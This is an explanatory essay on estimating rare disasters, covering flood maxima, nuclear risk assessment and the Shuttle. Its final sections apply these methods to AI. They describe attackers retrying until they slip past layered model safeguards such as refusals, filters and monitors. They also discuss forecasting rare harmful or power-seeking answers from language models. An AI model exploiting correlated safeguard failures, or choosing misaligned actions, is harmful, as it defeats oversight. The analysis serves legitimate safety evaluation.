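The physical method grew out of a flood in March 1913 that killed more than 600 people in Ohio, Indiana and other states. Engineers planning defences for the Miami River in Ohio collected records of extreme storms from around the country and considered which could have struck their own valley. They assumed that storms and floods have a natural upper limit. Robert Horton, the leading hydrologist of the time, said that a small stream could no more produce a major Mississippi flood than a hen could lay an egg a yard wide, as the National Academies recount. Federal agencies standardised the method in the 1940s, and analysts still follow the same main steps to estimate probable maximum precipitation.

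Estimates of the largest possible rainfall start with a catalogue of extreme storms. Rain gauges are too sparse to catch the heaviest rain in a small storm, so investigators used to visit the area afterwards and measure the water in any container left outside. The record of 780 millimetres in four and a half hours near Smethport, Pennsylvania, in July 1942 was measured in a mason jar. The National Academies report that investigators tended to go where people had died or where a flood had damaged railways, so the catalogue probably omits many storms in thinly populated regions. Funding for the surveys also dwindled as federal dam building ended in the early 1980s.

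The second step, moisture maximisation, estimates how much more rain each storm would have dropped in the dampest possible air. Rainfall depends on the moisture in the air, the strength of the rising air, how efficiently the storm turns moisture into rain, and how long it lasts. Meteorologists in the 1940s couldn't measure the rising air. They assumed instead that at least one storm in the catalogue had come close to the greatest possible combination of rising air and efficiency, so that only its moisture needed adjusting:

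maximised rainfall = observed rainfall × (maximum moisture / moisture in the storm)

Moisture here means the depth of water that would result if all the vapour above a point condensed. Suppose a storm dropped 400 millimetres of rain from air holding 50 millimetres of water, and air at that place could hold at most 65. The ratio is 1.3, so the maximised rainfall is 520 millimetres.

In the third step, transposition, the analyst moves the storm to the basin above the dam. If the maximum moisture there is 60 millimetres, the analyst multiplies the 520 by 60/65 and gets 480. Further factors allow for mountains, which can increase the rain by forcing air upwards or reduce it by blocking moisture before it arrives. Analysts repeat the procedure for every storm that could plausibly have occurred over the basin. Traditionally, they then draw smooth curves over the highest results for different areas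 and durations, which fills gaps where the catalogue has no suitable storm.

To turn the rainfall into a probable maximum flood, engineers spread it over the basin hour by hour and use a runoff model to calculate the flow into the reservoir. The size of the flood also depends on how wet the soil already is. Over a basin of 100 square kilometres, 480 millimetres of rain is 48 million cubic metres of water. If dry soil absorbs 80 millimetres, only 40 million reach the river, so assuming saturated soil makes the flood 20% larger. A smaller storm that falls on melting snow may be enough to make a dam fail, so the heaviest rain does not always produce the most dangerous flood.

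### Why the maximum is uncertain

Each step depends on a judgement that another analyst could reasonably make differently. For example, the federal analysis allows the Smethport storm to occur anywhere in a belt about 1,000 miles long, from northern Alabama to central New York. The belt stops near the western crest of the Appalachians, on the assumption that such a storm could not cross the mountains. The National Academies call this plausible, but they found no compelling scientific argument for the boundary. Over much of the eastern United States, the estimated maximum for storms shorter than a day depends strongly on whether a place falls inside the belt.

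Moisture maximisation can underestimate the largest possible rainfall because it increases rainfall only in proportion to moisture, but damper air can also strengthen the storm. The National Academies cite research suggesting that the heaviest one-hour rainfall increases by 1.5 to 2 times the percentage increase in moisture. With 30% more moisture, that rainfall would increase by 45 to 60%, rather than 30%. Analysts also cap the moisture ratio at 1.5 to avoid excessive adjustments, but the National Academies found no clear justification for that limit.

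Estimates of a supposedly fixed physical limit have therefore changed a great deal. According to the National Academies, federal maxima for the eastern United States rose by 10 to 30% between 1947 and 1978. When federal meteorologists revised their estimates for 47 river basins in the Pacific Northwest, the one-hour maxima for December changed by between −42% and +98%. The meteorologists who devised the method originally called the result the "maximum possible precipitation" and later changed "maximum possible" to "probable maximum" to acknowledge the uncertainty, but they left the values unchanged.

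### The National Academies review

The 2024 review rejected the premise that rainfall has a known upper limit. It found no theory from basic physics that establishes such a limit, and the statistical evidence suggested that rainfall has none. In many analyses of rain gauges around the world, the estimated ξ is zero or positive, which means no limit, and more than 5,000 American flood records also suggest heavy tails. These analyses have the weaknesses of short records described above, so they cannot prove that rainfall is unlimited. They do mean that designers lack evidence for treating an estimated maximum as certain.

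Storms have also exceeded earlier rainfall estimates. An earlier National Academies review, from 1994, showed a curve through the world's record rainfalls that looked like an upper limit. For a duration of D hours, the curve gave 16.4 × D^0.48 inches, or about 3,250 millimetres over three days. In February 2007, a storm on the island of La Réunion exceeded it by 500 to more than 1,000 millimetres over periods of three to six days. Hurricane Harvey approached or exceeded some of the official American maxima for storms lasting several days, and the National Academies cite research showing that it could have dropped much more rain if it had followed a slightly different path. Harvey is stronger evidence against the method of estimating maxima than the La Réunion storm is, because the American estimates, unlike the curve, already included an allowance for storms worse than any observed.

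The committee also argued that an upper limit would be a poor design target even if one existed. In the earlier river example, if ξ is −0.3, the limit is 167 and the million-year flood is 166, so a designer gains almost nothing by using the limit. If ξ is −0.01, the million-year flood is 358 but the limit is 2,100, and a small change in the data could move the limit by thousands or remove it.

Estimates of the probability of exceeding the existing maxima have been imprecise. For the basin above Whittier Narrows Dam in California, the mean estimate is about 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ per year, but the uncertainty spans nearly three orders of magnitude. Some analysts have tried to measure the uncertainty by randomly varying the expert judgements and recording the spread of results. The National Academies warn that this measures only how unsure the experts are. If they all agreed, the spread would be zero,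 even though the catalogue would still contain too few storms.

The committee proposed redefining probable maximum precipitation as the depth of rain that has an extremely low annual probability of being exceeded, for a specified duration, place, area and climate period. It left federal and state agencies to choose the probability. The choice matters because more than 16,000 dams in the United States would probably kill people if they failed. If each had a 10⁻⁴ chance of failing in a given year, between one and two would fail each year on average. At 10⁻⁶, one would fail about every 60 years.

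The National Academies call the old standard successful because floods larger than the design criteria have very rarely caused failures. The 1994 review also advised against immediate widespread changes, partly because it found no clearly better alternative. The rarity of such failures suggests that the old estimates were usually high enough for the storms that occurred, but it is weak evidence about much rarer storms.

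The new definition also leaves the hardest problem unsolved, which is estimating the rain expected once in 10,000 to 10 million years from records that cover between 10 and a few hundred years. The committee wants to run detailed climate models enough times to produce the number of simulated storms that extreme value methods need. Simulating more years reduces the error from a small sample, but it doesn't correct errors in the model. The National Academies acknowledge that finer resolution alone will not make the models adequate, because their results are sensitive to approximations of cloud processes and turbulence. They therefore recommend a separate project to compare the models with observed storms before anyone relies on the simulations. They expect usable estimates within about a decade of the review.

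Some authorities had already adopted parts of this approach. Australian guidance has attached annual probabilities to its maxima since 1987, and several American dam agencies now consider the probability of a flood alongside the traditional standard. After the review, NOAA acknowledged that it was responsible for the next steps. A federal law, *Improving probable maximum precipitation estimates*, required the agency to begin consulting on a plan within 90 days. The plan must provide for new national estimates within six years of the review, by 2030, and at least every ten years after that. NOAA must consider the changing climate in each update. According to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises federal law, NOAA also had to publish guidance within two years, by mid-2026. The law requires NOAA to consider the committee's recommendations when it makes this plan, but not to adopt the new definition.

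### Evidence older than the instruments

Geologists can lengthen a flood record by looking for traces of floods that occurred before anyone measured the river. In sheltered places such as caves and the mouths of side streams, floodwater slows and drops layers of fine sand and silt. Radiocarbon dating of plant remains in a layer shows roughly when the flood occurred. The water must have risen at least as high as the layer, and a hydraulic model of the channel converts that height into a minimum flow. An old surface beside the river that no flood has disturbed gives an upper limit, because the water cannot have risen far above it since the surface formed.

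The US Army Corps of Engineers' *Annual Exceedance Probability of Extreme Events* (2008) uses such palaeoflood estimates, together with rainfall and runoff models, to extend flood curves beyond the historical data. Suppose geologists find that no flood on the example river has exceeded 250 cubic metres per second in 3,000 years. If ξ were 0.2, about 31 floods above that level would have been expected, so finding none practically rules this value out. If ξ were zero, fewer than two would have been expected, with a 19% chance of none. The geological record therefore excludes the heaviest tail, which the 50-year record could not do, but it cannot show whether the river's floods have an upper limit.

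This calculation assumes the river has changed little in 3,000 years. If its channel has deepened, the same water level now corresponds to a larger flow. Later floods may have washed away the deposits of earlier ones, which would make large floods seem rarer than they were. Sediment from a wetter or drier period may be a poor guide to flooding in the present climate.

Precariously balanced rocks, which are boulders on narrow bases that strong shaking would topple, provide a similar check on earthquake estimates. Geologists use a boulder's shape and the way it rests on its base to estimate how much shaking it could withstand. They estimate how long it has stood from rare isotopes that build up in rock exposed to cosmic rays. Suppose a hazard model predicts shaking strong enough to topple a particular rock once every 2,000 years, and the rock has stood for 10,000 years. If the model were right,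 the rock would have had a 0.7% chance of surviving. By the zero-failure rule, its survival supports a 95% upper bound of about one such earthquake in 3,300 years.

The argument depends on accurate estimates of the rock's strength and age. Erosion may have made the rock precarious much more recently than isotope dating suggests. There is also a selection effect, since geologists can study only the rocks that are still standing, and these may be sturdier than they look. Balanced rocks can show that a hazard estimate is too high for their location, but their absence from a place is little evidence that the estimate there is too low, because suitable boulders may never have formed.

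### When the methods fail

The statistical method can give the wrong limit when floods have different causes. Suppose melting snow causes the example river's ordinary floods, with ξ = −0.1 and an upper limit of 300. A hurricane also reaches the basin once a century on average, and one hurricane in five causes a flood above 300, so such floods occur on average once in 500 years. But there is a 61% chance that a 50-year record contains no hurricane, and the assessor would then conclude from the snowmelt floods that floods above 300 are impossible. The National Academies describe this problem for mixtures of storm types, and for dry regions where most years have no large event. To correct for it, the assessor can estimate how often each type of storm occurs and how large its floods are, and combine the results. This works only if the assessor knows about every type and has enough examples of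 each.

The physical method already separates storm types, but the boundaries between them are uncertain. The remains of Hurricane Ida in 2021 produced rain close to the official maximum in the northeastern United States. Analysts could plausibly classify that storm in three ways, and their choice would change the estimates for other places.

Climate change affects both methods because past storms come from a different population than future ones. Warmer air can hold about 7% more moisture per degree Celsius. A modest increase in flood size can make extreme floods much more frequent. If every flood on the example river became 10% larger and ξ were zero, the old 10,000-year flood would occur about once in 2,700 years. Statisticians can let the parameters of the curve change with time or temperature, but the National Academies report that this approach currently works only down to annual probabilities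 of about one in 1,000. Analysts using the physical method can raise the moisture limit for a warmer climate, but this does not account for changes in the paths or frequency of storms. At the time of the review, Colorado was the only state whose official maxima explicitly included climate change.

Neither method can account for a mechanism that is missing from both the record and the analyst's model. A landslide into a reservoir can send a wave over the dam on a dry day, and the failure of an upstream dam can release more water than any storm. More years of rainfall data would not reveal these mechanisms, and a higher rainfall maximum would protect against them only by luck. Similarly, the tsunami estimates for the Fukushima nuclear plant assumed smaller offshore earthquakes than the one that struck in 2011.

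## Calculating the probability of an accident that has never happened

Extreme value statistics need a record of smaller events of the same kind, and a reactor that has run safely for years has no such record for meltdowns. But its pumps, valves and generators fail often enough for engineers to count the failures. Probabilistic risk assessment combines these counts to estimate the probability of an accident that nobody has seen. The estimate is only as good as the analyst's list of paths to the accident and knowledge of which failures tend to happen together.

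### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree starts with an initiating event, a disturbance that the safeguards have to handle, and follows what could happen next. Suppose a reactor loses power from the grid once in ten years on average. The core still produces heat after shutdown, and any of three safeguards can cool it: an emergency generator that runs the electric pumps, a steam-driven pump that needs no electricity, and a portable pump that operators connect by hand. The tree branches at each safeguard, depending on whether it works. Only the path on which all three fail leads to core damage. If each fails once in 100 demands and the failures are independent, the frequency of that path is

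0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁷ per year

or once in ten million years.

An analyst can get the figure of one in 100 from a fault tree, which works backwards from a failure to its causes. If any one of several causes is enough, the analyst joins them with an "or" gate and adds their probabilities, which is accurate enough when the probabilities are small. If several causes must occur together, the analyst joins them with an "and" gate and multiplies. Suppose the generator fails if its engine does not start (probability 0.006), if its circuit breaker does not close (0.0015), or if it loses cooling. It loses cooling only if both of its cooling pumps fail. Each pump fails one time in 20, so the probability that both fail is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. Adding the three probabilities gives the generator a 0.01 probability of failure.

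Multiplying the safeguards' failure bounds is valid only if their failures are independent, and testing each safeguard separately provides no evidence that they are. If they are independent, dividing the problem up takes far less testing. By the zero-failure rule, 300 demands on one safeguard without a failure support a bound of one failure in 100. So 900 tests could support a claim that all three fail together at most once in a million demands, with about 85% confidence that every bound holds, whereas testing them as one system would take three million.

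### Safeguards that fail together

In a common-cause failure, one cause disables several safeguards. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) contains many examples. At the Kewaunee reactor in 1975, beads of resin leaked into a water tank and clogged the strainers of all three emergency feedwater pumps. One pump ran on steam, which would have protected it against a power failure but did not protect it against the resin.

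A simple way to allow for such causes is to assume that a fixed share of each safeguard's failures, called beta, comes from something that disables all the safeguards at once. If beta is 5%, the probability that all three fail is

0.05 × 0.01 + (0.95 × 0.01)³ ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁴

This is about 500 times the independent figure of 10⁻⁶. In the example, core damage would occur once in 20,000 years instead of once in ten million. Nearly all of the probability comes from the first term, so more safeguards of the same kind would hardly help. A fourth safeguard would cut the independent figure to 10⁻⁸ but leave the first term unchanged.

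Beta is also hard to measure when it is small. To bring the first term down to 10⁻⁶, beta would have to be 0.01%. Showing with 95% confidence that beta is that low would take 30,000 recorded failures, none of which had a shared cause. At one failure per 100 demands, recording that many failures would take three million demands, as many as testing the whole system. Engineers can reduce beta by using different types of equipment in separate rooms, but they have to estimate the remaining beta from similar equipment or from judgement.

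### The Reactor Safety Study

The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975) was the first attempt to calculate the risk of a nuclear plant in this way. The NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, began the study in 1972 under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer. In 1957, the commission had published an upper bound on the consequences of a large reactor accident, but nobody then thought it possible to estimate the probability. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, earlier estimates of accident probabilities had been wildly inconsistent, and one official questioned whether to attempt the study before anyone knew how to do it.

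The analysts examined two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 others. In a press release that its chairman, Hendrie (1979), later quoted to Congress, the NRC claimed that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities. It put the yearly chance that a reactor accident would kill someone living near a plant at one in five billion.

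The operating record could not support figures anywhere near that low. By 1978, the United States had only about 300 reactor-years of commercial experience with its largest reactors. With no core melt in that time, the 95% upper bound on the core-melt rate was about one in 100 per reactor-year, so any lower figure had to come from the event and fault trees.

### What the Lewis review found

In 1977, after a congressman complained about the study's executive summary, the NRC asked seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. They included past critics and defenders of it. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) called the method sound but much of its execution poor. They could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they were sure the study greatly understated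 the uncertainty.

Lewis and colleagues' sharpest criticism concerned common-cause failure. The analysts had to estimate the probability that three adjacent control rods, which stop the chain reaction, would all fail to enter the core. One rod fails about once in 10,000 demands. If the rods fail independently, the probability that all three fail is 10⁻¹². If one rod failure in 100 involves all three, it is 10⁻⁶. The analysts had no good evidence for choosing between these figures, so they took the square root of their product, 10⁻⁹. An ordinary average would have been about 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind", and they considered 10⁻¹² too absurd to use even as a bound.

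Operating experience allowed a better estimate. During a test at a German reactor of American design, operators had found the whole emergency shutdown system inoperable. One such failure in 659 reactor-years is a rate of 1.5 × 10⁻³ per year. With monthly tests, a broken system would go unnoticed for two weeks on average, so the chance that it is broken when needed is about 6 × 10⁻⁵. That was four to five times the study's own estimate. A single failure is thin evidence, but it is evidence about the whole system. Where data are too scarce even for this, Lewis and colleagues preferred to state upper and lower bounds and carry both through the calculation.

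The study estimated the error in its final probabilities at a factor of 5 either way, which Lewis and colleagues considered too small. Some distributions rested on only a few data points, and the analysts had not allowed for differences between the two reactors they studied and the other 98. For example, many reactors lacked an automatic pump trip that reduced one contribution to the risk by a factor of ten.

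Understating the uncertainty also makes the average risk look too low. The study reported medians and mostly used log-normal distributions, whose long upper tail pulls the average above the median. If the stated range covers 90% of the probability, the average is about 1.6 times the median when the range is a factor of 5 either way, and about 17 times the same median when it is a factor of 50.

Omitted paths are harder to allow for. A real plant has perhaps billions of possible sequences of events, and analysts can examine only a small selection. Lewis and colleagues considered a complete list impossible even in principle, and they were not convinced by the study's conclusion that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by human error added almost nothing to the risk. They disagreed among themselves about how much the omissions mattered. Some thought that unidentified sequences would at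 most multiply the total by a small factor, partly because nobody had found an important new one since the study was published. Frank von Hippel, another physicist on the panel, doubted that the method could ever give high confidence in a core-melt probability well below the limit set by experience.

Some of the errors made the study too pessimistic. It gave little credit to operators who improvise during an accident, and its analysts often chose cautious values out of regulatory habit. The consulting firm Science Applications, Inc. argued in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* that the average risk was most likely 12 times too high, and at most 4 times too low. But the firm, which defended the study, agreed with Lewis that the error ranges were too narrow, by a factor of 13 in its estimate. Lewis said in *Nuclear Reactors*, a television programme from The MacNeil/Lehrer Report,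 that he thought Rasmussen agreed too.

In January 1979, the NRC accepted the findings. In a statement to Congress, Hendrie withdrew any endorsement of the executive summary and said the NRC no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable. The NRC still wanted its staff to use the method more, mainly to compare designs and rank accident sequences. Errors in absolute probabilities matter less for these uses because some of them affect both sides of a comparison.

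### Three Mile Island

About ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, part of a reactor's core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The reactor lost its normal feedwater, a relief valve stuck open and let coolant escape, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling.

The accident supported the study's ranking of risks. WASH-1400 had identified disturbances in normal operation, small leaks and human error as important contributors, and all three played a part. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not reflect this ranking.

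The accident was much weaker evidence about the overall probability. One accident in several hundred reactor-years is compatible, at 90% confidence, with true rates spanning a factor of about 90. The accident ruled out the most optimistic claims but could not show whether the study's central estimate was a few times too high or too low.

### Near misses as evidence

Lewis and colleagues had also recommended analysing precursors, events that complete part of the path to an accident without reaching it. After an inquiry into Three Mile Island called for a systematic review of operating experience, the NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme. Analysts take the plant's event tree and fault trees, treat the initiating event and the observed failures as certain, and leave the remaining equipment at its usual failure probability, even if it worked on the day. The result is the conditional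 probability of core damage.

In the earlier example, suppose the grid fails and the emergency generator does not start, but the steam-driven pump cools the core. If failures are independent, the conditional probability of core damage is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. If 5% of failures have a shared cause, the probability is about one in 20, because the cause that stopped the generator might have stopped the other safeguards.

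If equipment was broken but no initiating event occurred, the analysts calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. Suppose the generator had been broken for 45 days before anyone noticed. The chance of losing the grid in that time is about 1.2%, and the chance that the other two safeguards would both fail is 1 in 10,000, so the fault raised the probability of core damage by about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶. The NRC generally counts an event as a precursor at 10⁻⁶ or above and as a significant precursor at 10⁻³ or above. The table shows some of the significant precursors.

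| Date | Reactor | What happened | Probability of core damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1975 | Browns Ferry 1 | An engineer looking for air leaks with a candle started a fire that disabled the emergency core cooling | 0.4 |
| November 1975 | Kewaunee | Resin clogged all three emergency feedwater pumps | 0.03 |
| September 1977 | Davis-Besse | A relief valve stuck open after lifting nine times | 0.001 |
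| March 1978 | Rancho Seco | Instruments lost power and misled the operators, and the steam generators boiled dry | 0.3 |
| February 1983 | Salem 1 | Both automatic shutdown breakers jammed, and jammed again three days later | 0.005 |
| February 2002 | Davis-Besse | Cracked nozzles leaked and damaged the reactor vessel head, among other faults | 0.006 |

Precursors can provide much more information about accident risk than a clean record does. The NRC lists 21 significant precursors between March 1975 and January 1979, and their probabilities add up to about 0.83 expected core-damage accidents. Treated as independent events, they had a 63% chance of producing at least one. Someone who counted only core melts would have seen no accidents in that period. The 1977 valve failure at Davis-Besse resembled the one at Three Mile Island 18 months later. But Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco account for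 84% of the total, so its reliability depends mostly on the analysis of those two events.

Precursor analysis also has the same gaps as the trees it uses. Most of the NRC's plant models still omit internal fires, floods or both, although a fire caused the worst event in the table. Analysts have to assess those hazards separately, often only qualitatively.

In recent years, the precursors have been fewer and milder. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 74 between 2015 and 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period since the programme began. The NRC found no rising trend and took this as a sign that the industry was managing its risks effectively. However, two losses of grid power account for about 65% of the total risk from the 74 events. The number of precursors is therefore a poor guide to the total risk, which one more event of that size could raise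 substantially.

### The Space Shuttle

NASA had many near misses before it lost the Space Shuttle Challenger in January 1986, but its managers took them as evidence that the Shuttle was safe. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the Rogers Commission report, reported that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle ranged from about one in 100 to one in 100,000 per flight. The higher figures came from working engineers and the lowest from management. At one in 100,000, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

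The record of other rockets supported the higher figures. Of nearly 2,900 earlier flights with solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about one in 24. Feynman thought a failure rate of one in 50 was reasonable for mature designs, and that special care could bring it somewhat below one in 100. Each Shuttle carried two such rockets. NASA officials replied that the figures came from unmanned flights, and that the chance of success on a manned flight was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it should be.

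Before hot gas escaped through a booster joint and destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, the rubber seals in these joints had eroded on several flights. In one case the erosion reached a third of the depth at which a seal had failed in a test, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had not expected any erosion, so it was a sign that nobody understood the joint. A precursor analyst would have asked how likely deeper erosion was on the next flight.

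Estimates for the main engines differed just as widely. Management put the chance of failure at one in 100,000, the manufacturer's engineers at one in 10,000, NASA's own engineers at one in 300, and an independent consultant at one or two in 100. Feynman made a rough estimate from the test record. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, with only three failures in the second half. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. Each engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, so his guess gives a chance of one in 500 per engine per mission, not counting known problems that engineers had not yet solved.

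NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or about one in 68, before retiring the fleet in 2011. If the true risk had been one in 100,000 per flight, the chance of two or more losses would have been less than one in a million. If it had been one in 100, the chance would have been 39%. Feynman collected the estimates after the first loss, so hindsight may have influenced the engineers. The 110 flights after Challenger, which included the loss of Columbia in 2003, are a fairer test. If management's figure of one in 100,000 had been right, the chance of any loss in those flights would have been about one in 900.

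The engines caused neither loss. By the zero-failure rule, 135 flights without an engine-caused loss exclude only risks above about one in 45 per flight, so the record does not settle the dispute about the engines.

### Attempts to apply the method to AI

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) proposes a version of the method for AI systems, in which analysts trace paths from hazards to harm and estimate the likelihood and severity of each. It covers harms to society as well as technical failures. The main obstacle is listing the paths. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) points out that the traditional method assumes engineers can identify most of the ways a system can fail in advance. This is harder for a language model, because it works in open-ended settings and its reasoning is hard to inspect. Its wrong answers can also look right, which makes its failures harder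 to notice and count than those of a pump that stops.

Misuse of AI for cyberattacks is easier to break into steps, because such attacks already happen without AI. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) concerns one step, a criminal group's attempt to develop and deploy malware. The researchers knew which security puzzles a model could solve and how long the fastest human team had taken on each. They had no data on how solving such puzzles affects real crime, so they invited 20 experts to estimate it, and 11 agreed. They fitted a curve to the answers, giving less weight to estimates on which the experts disagreed. For the models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, they concluded that AI might raise the likelihood of success by 5 to 10%. That figure is now out of date, and it doesn't cover the number of attacks or the damage from each.

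*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) covers more of the path. The researchers gathered data on the risk without AI, then estimated how a model with given benchmark scores would change the volume of attacks, their effectiveness and their targets. Both human experts and language models supplied estimates. The researchers connected the estimates in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each probability can depend on others, and sampled from it to get a range for the total risk. The main result is the proportional increase in expected harm, the kind of relative comparison that Lewis and colleagues trusted more than absolute probabilities.

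Multiplying estimates can make the result very uncertain. Suppose a path has five factors, and experts can estimate each only to within a factor of 3 either way. If their errors are independent, the product is uncertain by a factor of about 12 either way. If they all err in the same direction, it can be wrong by a factor of 243. Estimates, like safeguards, can fail from a common cause. Shared errors are plausible when the same few experts estimate every factor, or when language models trained on similar text do.

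Attackers also undermine the calculation, since they can keep trying until an attack works. Suppose an AI developer has three safeguards against misuse: the model's trained refusals, a filter on its answers and a monitor that blocks suspicious users. Each misses one attack in 100. If they fail independently, an attacker who tries 1,000 different attacks has a 0.1% chance of getting past all three. If 5% of each safeguard's misses have a shared cause that makes all three fail together, the chance is 39%.

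Unlike reactor engineers, AI developers can attack all the safeguards together thousands of times at little cost. If three of 6,000 attacks got through, the developers could estimate the combined failure rate directly, without assuming that the safeguards fail independently. The estimate would apply only to attacks like the ones they tried.

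## Estimating how often a model will do what it never did in testing

AI developers can count how many test attacks get past a model's safeguards, but the count is often zero for the behaviours they fear most. Once the model is in a popular service, those behaviours have billions of chances to occur. Researchers have tried to estimate how often the behaviours will occur by extrapolating from queries that came close to producing them, by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, and by analysing the model's internal calculations.

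### From test scale to deployment scale

If a model completes 100,000 test queries without a failure, the 3/n rule gives a 95% upper bound on its failure rate of three in 100,000. A deployment of a billion similar queries could therefore still produce about 30,000 failures. To lower that figure to one, testers would need three billion queries without a failure, three times as many as in the deployment.

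Tests can miss rare abilities in the same way. Suppose a model solves a hard task once in 10,000 attempts. A test of 1,000 attempts has a 90% chance of missing this ability, since 0.9999^1,000 is about 0.90. A user who makes 50,000 attempts can expect about five successes and has a 99% chance of at least one. These successes are useful only if the user can recognise them, as an attacker can by running every attempted exploit and keeping those that work. A user who can't check the answers won't know which five or so of the 50,000 are correct.

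A failure rate depends on both how often users send a dangerous query and how often the model fails when it gets one. For example, one model might always fail on one in a million queries and never on the rest, while another has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on each query. Both would fail about 1,000 times in a billion queries. But if testers send 1,000 different queries 100 times each, they have a 0.1% chance of seeing the first model fail and about a 10% chance of seeing the second fail.

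### Forecasting from queries that almost fail

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can produce 9,999 refusals and one harmful answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance of the harmful answer the query's elicitation probability. A test of 1,000 queries may produce no failures, but it still matters whether the worst query had a one-in-a-thousand or a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing one. Like the near misses at nuclear plants, queries with relatively high elicitation probabilities provide information that a count of failures leaves out.

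Jones and colleagues forecast the highest elicitation probability in a larger set of queries, and the share of queries above a chosen threshold. They also forecast the chance of at least one failure if the model answers each query once, which is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

where p₁ to pₙ are the elicitation probabilities. This chance can be high even if no single query is dangerous. If each of 100,000 queries has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

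Their method applies extreme value theory to the most dangerous test queries.

1. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p). The score rises with p but has no upper limit, so extrapolating it never gives a probability above 1.
2. They take the ten highest scores and work out what share of the test queries scored at least as high as each.
3. They fit a straight line that relates the logarithm of this share to the score.
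4. They extend the line to a share of 1/n, which gives the expected score of the worst query among n, and convert that score back into a probability.

On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability by the same factor. Suppose the highest probability is 10⁻⁶ among 100 queries and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. The logarithm has gone from −6 to −4, a factor of two-thirds. Multiplying by two-thirds again gives −2.67, so the forecast for 10,000 queries is 10^(−2.67), or about 0.2%. The middle column of the table continues this example. The other columns show the forecasts if the highest probability among the 1,000 queries had been about three times lower or higher.

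| Number of queries | Worst of 1,000 fails 1 time in 32,000 | 1 time in 10,000 | 1 time in 3,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.04% | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| 100,000 | 0.3% | 1.7% | 6.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.3% | 6.5% | 20% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 16% | 45% | 73% |

At 100,000 queries, the highest forecast is 22 times the lowest. Fitting the line to ten scores makes it less sensitive to any one query, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the result still depends on which queries are in the test.

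The straight line also assumes that the shape parameter ξ is zero for the scores, so that their tail is neither bounded nor heavy. Jones and colleagues justify this by analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training, and they leave tests of other shapes to future work. Ten scores are too few to check the assumption, because the standard error of ξ would be about 0.32 by the formula used for floods. The best evidence for it is therefore the accuracy of the forecasts.

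### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiment concerned instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without trained refusals wrote 100,000 queries. Jones and colleagues made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these queries and compared them with the results for up to 90,000 others. For most forecasts, they measured the probability that a model would give one fixed sentence containing a key fact, which they could calculate from the model's word probabilities without sampling thousands of answers. When they forecast the share of queries above a threshold, they used the probability of a single keyword instead.

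The table shows each forecast's typical error as a multiple of the true value, in either direction. The last column is for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

| Forecast | Extreme value fit | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 47 times | 235 times |
| Share of queries above a threshold | 6 times | 4,500 times |
| Chance of at least one failure | 19 times | 330 times |

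Fitting the tail separately was clearly better than extrapolating from average queries. More test queries also helped. For the highest elicitation probability, going from 100 to 1,000 test queries reduced the typical error from a factor of about 100 to about 22. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. For the typical error to be this large, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 100 on average.

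The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, so they cannot serve as 95% bounds. A developer could add a safety margin based on past errors, but Jones and colleagues did not calculate one, and they list uncertainty estimates among future improvements.

A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku came closer to real use. Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each query and counted any that contained a keyword for the substance. In some cases, no test query had an elicitation probability above 50%, but a query in the larger set did. The forecasts predicted this in 75% of those cases.

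The method also worked for power-seeking and other misaligned choices. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that developers give a model, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions under each. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were wrong by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the bell curve. On questions where no test prompt had made the misaligned answer more likely than not, their average error rose to 14 points and the bell curve's to 18. They note that a model's multiple-choice answers may differ from what it does in open-ended work.

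The largest extrapolation they checked covered about three orders of magnitude. They expect the line to extend to billions of queries, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion is an extrapolation of six orders of magnitude. The errors hardly changed between 10,000 and 90,000 queries, which is encouraging, but that range is less than one order of magnitude.

### Sampling from an unsafe version of the model

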